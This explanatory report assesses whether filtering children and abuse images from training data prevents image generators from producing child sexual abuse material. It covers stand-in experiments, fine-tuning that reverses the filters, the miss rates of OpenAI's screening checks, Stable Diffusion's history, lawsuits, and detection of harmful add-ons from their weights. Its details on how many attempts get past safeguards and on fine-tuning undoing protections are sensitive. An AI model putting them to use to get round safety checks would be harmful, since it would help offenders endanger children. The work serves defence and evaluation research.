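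Kale and colleagues tested composition with photographs of celebrities and two harmless features, hair colour and glasses. They trained models on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and up to 4,000 of people with glasses who weren't blonde. The models produced pictures of blonde people in glasses, although no training picture showed one.

The combination became sharply more common as the number of training examples increased. It appeared in about 0.1% of the output with 750 pictures of people in glasses, and in 1.5% with 1,000.

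These shares describe what the models tended to produce. In another test, with black hair instead of blonde, the team measured what the models could produce by changing how it generated pictures. With only 64 training pictures of people in glasses, 9% of the output showed the combination, and with 250, 27% did. A developer who looks only at a model's usual output could therefore wrongly conclude that it cannot combine two things.

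Kale and colleagues cautiously conclude that partial cleaning could work, because a model that sees fewer examples of a concept than the threshold would rarely combine it with anything else. But with only 64 examples, nearly one picture in ten already showed the combination. They list as an open problem whether a filter that removes, say, 99.9% of the unwanted images would stop a model from learning to produce CSAM.

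What a model learns from the remaining images depends partly on whether their number or their share of the data matters. LAION-Face had about 4.1 million images of children before filtering. A filter with 99.9% recall would leave about 4,100, far more than Kale's 64 pictures. But those 4,100 would be only 0.014% of the remaining data, while Kale's 64 were 1.6% of their dataset. The imitation thresholds suggest that a small share offers little protection, since a few hundred pictures among billions were enough to imitate a face. But imitating a named person is a different task from combining two concepts, and nobody seems to have tested the latter at so small a share.

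### Training with and without the children

Creţu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether filtering protects children. They trained image generators from scratch on CC3M and LAION-Face, and matching generators on filtered versions of the two datasets. After filtering, 0.6% of the images in CC3M and 2.1% of those in LAION-Face still showed a child.

The two models in each pair had the same design and random starting values and were trained on the data in the same order, so differences between the images they generated should come from the filtering. The team used a child wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. It chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

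The team recruited 1,135 people online to judge the pictures. About five people rated each one, on a scale from −3 (very confident that it doesn't show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it does). A rating of 1 or more counted as a success. Each person saw 12 pictures, all from the same model and experiment, so they couldn't compare one model's output with another's.

#### From one attempt to many

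Someone who wants a particular picture can keep trying, so a low success rate on a single attempt may offer little protection. If an attempt succeeds with probability *r*, it fails with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Creţu and colleagues report the smallest number of attempts that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. If 23% of attempts succeed, that number is 12, because 11 attempts give a 94.4% chance and 12 give 95.7%.

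| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed with automatically improved descriptions | 9 | 7 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
| Average age of the child, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

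Filtering reduced the success rate, and raters were more than two points less confident, on the seven-point scale, that a picture from the filtered model showed a child wearing glasses. But 12 attempts correspond to a success rate of 22% to 24% per attempt, and 9 attempts to 28% to 31%, so someone who tried a dozen times would very probably succeed.

The filter reduced the success rate to about one attempt in four, but a secure model would need a far lower rate. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could require success to take a very long time, for example 20 years. At five seconds per attempt, 20 years allows about 126 million attempts, so the success rate could be no higher than about one in 42 million.

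#### What the age difference means

The children in the filtered models' pictures looked older. After adjusting for style and quality, the team estimated the age gap at 7.9 years for CC3M and 7.3 for LAION-Face, or about 6.5 years with the improved descriptions.

This effect is larger than the number of attempts suggests, because a picture of a 17-year-old counts as a success just as a picture of a toddler does. The average age in the filtered models' successes was about 15, so many must have shown older teenagers, whom raters can easily confuse with young adults. The filter therefore made young children considerably harder to depict, at least until somebody altered the model. The law protects 17-year-olds too, so a model that depicts only older teenagers would still fail the team's test.

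Fine-tuning reversed most of this. The CC3M model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The age gap shrank to 2.6 and 3.3 years. The paper's introduction rounds this to 2 years, which overstates how much fine-tuning narrowed the gap.

The team also altered models so that they would depict one particular child, and found no significant difference between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The comparison used only 120 pictures and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But the result is unsurprising, because altering a model this way supplies the information that filtering removed.

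Creţu and colleagues conclude that child filtering gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. "None" is slightly too strong, given the remaining age gap, but fine-tuning removes almost all of the protection, so filtering won't stop a determined offender.

### A concept the model never saw

The filter had missed some of the children, so a developer could reasonably hope that a perfect filter would do better. To test this, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that was absent from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, after the version of Stable Diffusion they used was trained.

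The unaltered model never produced Sprigatito, either from its name or from 20 detailed descriptions that the team tried five times each. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, by one team member's count. "Gatito" is Spanish for "small cat", so the name might have helped. When the team scrambled the letters of the name and fine-tuned the model more extensively, 85 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

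A perfect filter would therefore help protect a closed-weight model but not an open-weight one. Even for closed-weight models, the benefit is uncertain, because 100 failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to 3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, about 100 more attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Sprigatito is also an easier concept to teach than "child", because it always has the same colours and markings and the model had already learned what cats look like. But the filtered models had also learned what adults look like, so "child" may not be much harder to add.

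### What disappears along with the children

Pictures of children also contain mothers, toys and classrooms, so filtering out pictures of children removes examples of those too. Creţu and colleagues used their models to generate 50 pictures each of a playground, a mother and a woman.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | No significant change | Much less recognisable |
| Mother | More recognisable, looks 12.5 years older | Looks 8.8 years older, more often a painting or other stylised picture |
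| Woman | No significant change | More often stylised |

The playground result probably reflects how the datasets were assembled. Every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and most faces in playground images are children's, so the filter removed most of those images. More than half of CC3M's images show no people, so enough images of empty playgrounds remained for the model to learn from. Mothers may have become easier to recognise in CC3M because children no longer appeared beside them.

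A standard quality score would not have revealed most of this. The team compared its filtered and unfiltered models using a common measure of how closely generated pictures match real ones, and found a significant change in only two of eight comparisons. A developer who relies on that score could report that filtering had barely reduced quality, without noticing that mothers in the model's pictures looked a decade older.

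Some of the damage might have come from the filter's many false positives, so the team trained more models using filters that wrongly flagged far fewer images. In the models trained on LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised. However, new problems appeared in the models trained on CC3M, where playgrounds became less recognisable and mothers more stylised. Some side effects come from removing images of children, so a more precise filter doesn't avoid them.

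Larger datasets would contain more playgrounds without children, so the models should have less trouble drawing one. But if a filter removes young mothers more often than old ones, the remaining mothers will be too old however large the dataset is. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which images of children help a model to depict them. If distant figures or a visible hand contribute little, developers could leave those pictures in and concentrate on removing the ones that contribute more.

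### Where filtering has worked

Filtering looked much more effective in two other experiments. In 2021, OpenAI removed pictures of people from the data it used to train an image generator called GLIDE. According to Creţu and colleagues, the developers then couldn't get the model to produce any images of people, harmful or harmless.

That is strong protection against misuse by prompting, but the resulting model can't draw a portrait, a football match or a crowded street. No major commercial generator has that limit today. Creţu's team removed only images of children to test whether a narrower filter would be enough.

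The other experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtered the text used to train language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The aim was to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler filter, used on part of the data, ran those documents through a classifier and kept the ones labeled harmless.

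The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but scored no better than chance on one version of a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They resisted relearning the filtered subject even when the team fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about it, over 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards the team tested for comparison.

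A filtered model could still answer correctly when the team gave it a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after training helped with this, but none of the team's defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

### Why the results differ

The language models resisted long fine-tuning, while a short run was enough to change the image generators. This may be partly because the language models had less forbidden material left to learn from, since O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. But that can't be the main reason, because Stable Diffusion learned the character Sprigatito easily despite having no pictures of it in its original training data.

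The kind of knowledge probably matters more. A language model can't work out the result of a particular laboratory experiment from general biology, so it has to learn each such fact separately, and the test covers hundreds of them. An image generator that can draw adults already has most of what it needs to draw a child, such as faces, skin, hair, clothes and lighting, so fine-tuning has to supply only the difference.

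GLIDE fits this explanation because its training data contained no images of adults from which the model could generalize to children. If the explanation is right, filtering works best against things that a model can't assemble from what is left. It should remove detailed technical knowledge more effectively than it removes one kind of person from a model that can draw all the others.

The experiments also count success differently. O'Brien and colleagues report the average score over about a thousand questions, so a model that really knew a quarter of the answers would count as largely ignorant. An image generator that succeeds a quarter of the time gives its user the picture within a dozen attempts. A language model would look much less safe if it got credit for one correct answer in 12 tries. Image filtering clearly lowered the generator's average success rate, so it would look better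 if judged by that average.

Kale and colleagues cite both the language-model work and GLIDE as evidence that filtering can reduce harmful abilities. That is fair, but neither shows that removing images of children, or removing CSAM, would be enough in a generator that can still draw people and nudity.

### How far a child in glasses can stand in

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't lawfully confirm whether their stand-in, glasses, behaves like CSAM. Their test covers only pictures with a visible face. Glasses are a small object on a part of the body that generators draw often, and abuse images are more complex. A model might therefore need more attempts or more examples to produce abuse images than the glasses test suggests.

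The test also doesn't separate two of the routes to a harmful picture, learning a combination directly and composing it. The filter probably missed some children who were wearing glasses, so the filtered models may have learned that combination directly. In the experiment by Kale and colleagues, no training picture showed both features, so it gives cleaner evidence of composition, though its pictures were simpler and showed only faces.

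Commercial models are much larger than the ones in either experiment, which probably makes filtering less effective. At the same recall, more child images remain in a larger dataset, and a better model combines concepts more easily. Creţu and colleagues therefore regard their CC3M result as an upper limit on the difficulty. As they expected, the LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts. But LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and the filter missed twice as large a share of the children in it, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to size.

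A developer can also filter more than this team did. The team filtered out children but not glasses, which corresponds to training a generator on plenty of adult pornography. Removing most of the sexual images as well would leave the model with fewer examples of both children and sexual content. Kale's threshold suggests that this could help a great deal against prompting, but neither experiment measured it. It would help less with an open-weight model, since fine-tuning can restore what the filter removed.

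For a closed-weight model, the number of attempts also matters because the model's owner can screen each one. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering on its own, but most companies combine it with other safeguards at deployment. A filter that raises the number of attempts from a few to a dozen gives those safeguards more chances to detect misuse. But the team warns that offenders can spread their attempts over several accounts, and that some may tolerate days of failed attempts because they see this as less risky than obtaining real abuse images.

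## What deployed image generators can still produce

The harmful images left in a dataset only partly determine what a finished product shows its users. The developer may train the model further to avoid harmful pictures, and the company that runs it may screen requests and finished images. If users can download the model, they can switch off the screening and retrain the model.

For a service that screens what it makes, the risk on each attempt is a product of two shares:

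harmful pictures delivered = share of attempts in which the model makes one × share of those that the checks miss.

Training data and later safety training affect how often a model produces harmful images, and screening affects what share of those images reaches the user. Someone with an open-weight model can run it without any screening, so that nothing is blocked, and can fine-tune it to produce harmful images more often.

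### A closed service

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives both shares for the company's image generator. A classifier screens each request before it reaches the generator. Another model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules, then checks the request's text, any uploaded pictures, and the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested this system with 3,112 prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures of every kind, including violent and sexual ones. An automated grader labeled the pictures that broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of those the checks caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request and can search the web before drawing. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI reran the prompts to collect more. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

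| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all attempts | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two modes let through almost the same share of attempts, even though the checks missed 12.5% of forbidden pictures in thinking mode and only 3.9% in the other mode. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so its checks had fewer forbidden pictures to catch. Those that remained were probably less blatant, which would explain the lower block rate.

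The two checks also missed largely different pictures. If their misses had been independent, both checks would have missed about 20 pictures in standard mode and 56 in thinking mode, which is close to the actual 27 and 58. Adding a second check therefore reduced misses nearly as much as multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. This was not true of the child detectors that Creţu and colleagues tested on LAION-Face.

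At a rate of 0.87%, somebody would need about 340 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one forbidden picture, and a company can close an account long before it makes that many suspicious requests. Creţu and colleagues' filtered models, which had no checks around them, took 9 to 12 attempts to produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. The comparison is loose because the two tests used requests for different things, and some of OpenAI's prompts probably succeed far more often than others.

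None of these figures is specific to child abuse images. OpenAI says it runs several additional evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but the card doesn't include their results. The 27 missed pictures could all be mild violence, or some could be much worse. Kale and colleagues caution more generally that prompts written by a company's testers may not resemble what offenders type.

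The card doesn't describe the training data either. Standard mode produced a forbidden image for 22% of the test prompts, so the model could still make many such images after whatever filtering OpenAI did. The checks provided most of the protection. A reader can't infer what the dataset contains from the 22% rate, because later training also affects the rate.

### The Stable Diffusion series

Open-weight image generators can come with a safety classifier, but users can turn it off, and they can easily reverse safety training by fine-tuning the model. What a model learned from its training data therefore matters more when its weights are open than when it runs as a closed service.

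Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best-documented case. According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the company Runway released the model in October 2022, building on research at a university in Munich, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, which Stability AI and Hugging Face had helped to fund.

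The developers had filtered these images only lightly, so the model learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. In December 2023, Stanford found that the data also contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) had already reported six months earlier, in *Generative ML and CSAM*, that people were using open image models to make CSAM.

For Stable Diffusion 2, the developers used LAION's detector to remove training images that scored high for NSFW content. But version 1.5 remained available, and many users kept using it or returned to it. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in a US class action allege Stability AI later weakened its stronger safeguards because users had complained.

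*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a rough measure of which models users preferred. It reports data on 63,288 LoRAs from a large model-sharing site. LoRAs are small add-on files that change what a model draws, for example by teaching it a new face or style. Only 4.0% of them were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 2.0% for versions 2 and 3 combined. FLUX, a newer family of open models, now accounts for 69%, and Stable Diffusion XL for 18.5%.

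#### Withdrawing a model

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, days after the researcher David Evan Harris asked the company why it was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

By then the model had been public for 22 months. Thorn found no sign that other sites with copies, such as GitHub and Civitai, had also removed it. Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

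Thiel asked for the withdrawal of all "tainted models" that can still produce abuse images. Repairing them instead would be difficult. Kale and colleagues explain that the only sure way to remove the influence of particular images is to retrain the model without them, which can be too expensive. Cheaper methods try to erase a concept from the finished model, but carefully chosen prompts can still bring it back. People who find abuse images in a dataset also usually can't retrain the model themselves.

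#### What the series can't separate

The series shows that a stricter filter offers little protection while people can still download a less filtered version. It is much weaker evidence about which training images gave version 1.5 its harmful abilities.

Thorn blames both the abuse images in the training data and the combination of adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children. The version 2 filter targeted pornography but would also have removed most of the abuse images, because nearly all the abuse images LAION later matched had very high NSFW scores. Comparing the two versions therefore can't show which of the two causes mattered more. To find out, somebody would have to retrain version 1.5 on the same pornography without the abuse images, then test it in a way the law mostly forbids. Version 2 also had a new text encoder, the part that interprets the user's description, so the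 filter can't account for every difference between the versions.

Offenders' preference for Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't settle how much harmful material was in its original training data. Thorn reported in 2024 that the most popular tools in communities dedicated to abuse were versions of 1.5 that had been further trained on adult pornography. Some offenders had also fine-tuned these versions on CSAM, and the resulting models had learned from at least two sets of images that the original developers never saw. Offenders may also have favoured 1.5 because hobbyists had already built so much for it.

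Thorn thinks that more careful data cleaning by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had been equally careful. This fits the fine-tuning results of Creţu and colleagues.

Thorn still wants developers to remove CSAM from training data, even where an offender could get the same result through composition or fine-tuning, because the images record the abuse of real children and what a model trains on slightly shapes everything it produces.

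### What counts of abuse images reveal

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 40% in the headline compares six months with twelve. The IWF's monthly average was 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

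The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a total of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reports that 3,443 of these were videos, an increase of 26,385%, which means there were 13 in 2024.

Subtracting the videos gives about 7,030 images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025. (The second number is slightly higher than the 4,512 published in October, and the IWF may have revised it.) The number of still images seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising steeply in 2026, so the 40% increase starts from a low year.

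The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) describes AI-generated material as a relatively small proportion of all reports. The 8,029 AI-generated images and videos were about 1.6% of the 514,831 abuse images and videos that the foundation assessed in 2025. Thorn found a similar share, around 1%, among files that circulated in a sample of offender communities in 2023 and 2024. Over that time, the photorealistic share of AI-generated abuse images in Thorn's samples rose from about 66% to 82.8%.

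These counts depend on where analysts look, and they exclude images that offenders make but don't share. They may also be too low because analysts can mistake realistic AI images for photographs. NCMEC's far larger totals of "AI-related" reports can't replace these counts, since most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's scan of its training data.

The counts also don't show how the pictures were made. An image in the IWF's total could come from a model that learned from abuse images left in its dataset, from one that combined what it learned from separate images of adults and children, or from one that an offender fine-tuned. A developer therefore can't use a rise or fall in the count to judge how well dataset filters work.

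#### Starting from a photograph

Some of these pictures are photographs of real children that someone has sexualised with an editing tool. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that ordinary editing software may have produced some of these images.

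Removing children from the training data probably helps less here than it does against text prompts, because the user supplies the child's face and body, and the model only needs to have learned what a naked body looks like. Filtering out sexual images would help more, as would checking uploaded pictures in a closed service, which OpenAI does.

### The lawsuit over xAI's training data

In a lawsuit filed on 26 August 2026, an abuse survivor suing as Jane Doe alleges that xAI trained its chatbot Grok on images of her childhood abuse, and that Grok then generated new sexual images in her likeness. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), this appears to be the first publicly reported suit to accuse xAI of training on CSAM.

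The complaint also argues that an abusive picture generated by Grok could help train the next version, because xAI's terms make Grok's output and public posts on X training data by default. The plaintiff wants compensation for victims, an order that stops xAI from generating or possessing such material, and the destruction of what exists.

xAI does not seem to have publicly answered these allegations. In a separate case, the company said that it had made more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026 and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. The reports may show that xAI looks for abuse by its users, but they don't show what was in its training data.

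A proposed class action in a federal court in California alleges that xAI trained Grok on child sex abuse images, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December 2026. A separate suit concerns Grok's sexual deepfakes of women. In late September, a judge refused to pause that suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

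A likeness of the plaintiff would not prove the claim about training, because Grok can also edit photographs that users upload. To learn her face from training data alone, Grok would probably need a few hundred pictures of her, if the imitation thresholds that Verma and colleagues estimated for Stable Diffusion apply to it. A large crawl could contain that many copies and variants of one victim's images, but nobody outside xAI can say whether Grok's training data did.

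Scanning the training data against hashes of the plaintiff's known images would provide better evidence, if xAI still has the data and a court orders a search. This would test only half of the complaint, since a picture newly generated by Grok would not be on any hash list. Finding Grok's own output in the training data would require a classifier or records of which pictures Grok had made.

Other cases concern who is responsible for what a model makes. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM, the first such case, while other plaintiffs were arguing that the company was to blame. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both sides. The class action that accuses Stability AI of weakening its safeguards also names xAI as a defendant. It now has five plaintiffs, who say people used the companies' tools to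 make sexual images of them as children.

### Testing a model without breaking the law

The ban on generating CSAM prevents testers from asking a model for it. Kale and colleagues point out that it would also be illegal to test whether a model has memorised abuse images by prompting for them and looking for copies. So although Stanford researchers showed that LAION-5B contained abuse images, researchers may not try to extract them from the models trained on it.

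Stand-in tests such as the glasses experiments avoid part of the problem. They are good for comparing two models or two filters, but they can't show how often attempts to generate abuse images succeed.

A developer can also test the concepts separately, by checking whether a model can generate adult nudity and whether it can generate ordinary images of children. If it can do both, the composition experiments justify assuming that it can combine them until tests show otherwise. If it can't do one of them, prompting alone is much less likely to produce abusive images, though fine-tuning could add the missing concept.

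#### Authorised tests

Britain now lets a minister authorise direct tests, but it has tightened the law for everyone else. Adapting a model to create such material or distributing the adapted model is now illegal, and developing one carries up to five years in prison, according to Pandey. Kale and colleagues also want a comparable exemption for testers in the United States, but Congress has not yet created one.

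Direct testing can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that a model is safe. If one attempt in four succeeds, a tester will almost certainly see a success within a dozen attempts. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.03% by the rule of three, and someone with a script and no account limits could make that many attempts in a day. Confirming that a model meets the 20-year standard suggested by Creţu and colleagues, about one success in 42 million attempts, would take about 126 million attempts without a success.

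An authorised tester could compare a company's published block rate with its rate for CSAM specifically, or check how well results with glasses predict results with abuse images. No such results seem to be public yet. The AI Security Institute, a government body, used only lawful stand-ins in the work on add-ons it published in July 2026.

### Finding harmful add-ons from their weights

Sites that host models have a similar problem with add-ons, because running a suspicious one to test it could produce illegal images. The uploader's description isn't reliable either, since an uploader can write anything. Only 21% of add-ons in the survey by Africa and colleagues came with a detailed training record. Some sites keep hash lists of known harmful models, but an exact hash matches only an identical file.

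Africa and colleagues instead examine the numbers in the add-on itself. An add-on changes the model by adding a table of numbers, Δ*W*, to some of the model's own tables. In a simplified version, when the model processes an input *x*, the add-on contributes

Δ*W* *x* = *γ* (*a*·*x*) *w*.

Here *a* determines which inputs activate the add-on, *γ* is its strength, and *w* is what it pushes the picture towards. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers the direction of *w* without running the model. The team does this for 16 tables in Stable Diffusion 1.5, joins the results into a list of 12,480 numbers, and trains an ordinary classifier on these lists, much as LAION trained one on image embeddings.

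The team used age as a stand-in for abuse material. It trained 300 add-ons on AI-generated faces of children, youths and adults, and tested whether the classifier could tell which age group each add-on had learned. The classifier scored 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The team also made 60 add-ons that showed the learned age only when the prompt contained a particular word. On these, the score dropped to 0.83 overall but was still 0.96 for children.

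An earlier method, by Suriyakumar and colleagues, also avoids generating images. It loads the add-on into a model, feeds in random noise and records the model's internal activity. In Africa and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0.967 on age but needed much more computing power. On a broader test with seven subjects, the two methods together did better than either alone.

#### How far this carries over

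The classifier scored 0.993 on equal numbers of children, youths and adults, but that doesn't predict its precision on a real site, where most add-ons have nothing to do with age. The team therefore ran it on 627 add-ons for birds, textures and other unrelated subjects, and it assigned none of them to an age group with confidence above 0.7. By the rule of three, up to about 0.5% of such add-ons could still be falsely flagged, or roughly 300 of the 63,288 in the survey, which is few enough for human reviewers to handle.

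Even a correctly flagged add-on would often be harmless, because a parent might train one on family photographs. The classifier detects children, not abuse, so a site could use it to decide what to review first, but not to report people automatically.

An age classifier could miss one of the most common ways of generating child sexual abuse material. The models that Thorn found to be most popular among offenders had been trained further on adult pornography, and relied on what the original model had learned about how children look. An add-on made the same way would have no children in its training images for the classifier to detect. A second classifier for sexual content could flag the add-on, but would also flag every add-on for legal adult pornography.

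Africa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the method works on add-ons that combine children with sexual content, since they tested none. They also didn't test it on add-ons that change only the text encoder, and each family of models needs its own classifier. They found two moderately effective ways to evade the method, which they have not published. The method needs no description, generated picture or graphics card, so investigators could also use it on files that offenders exchange privately.
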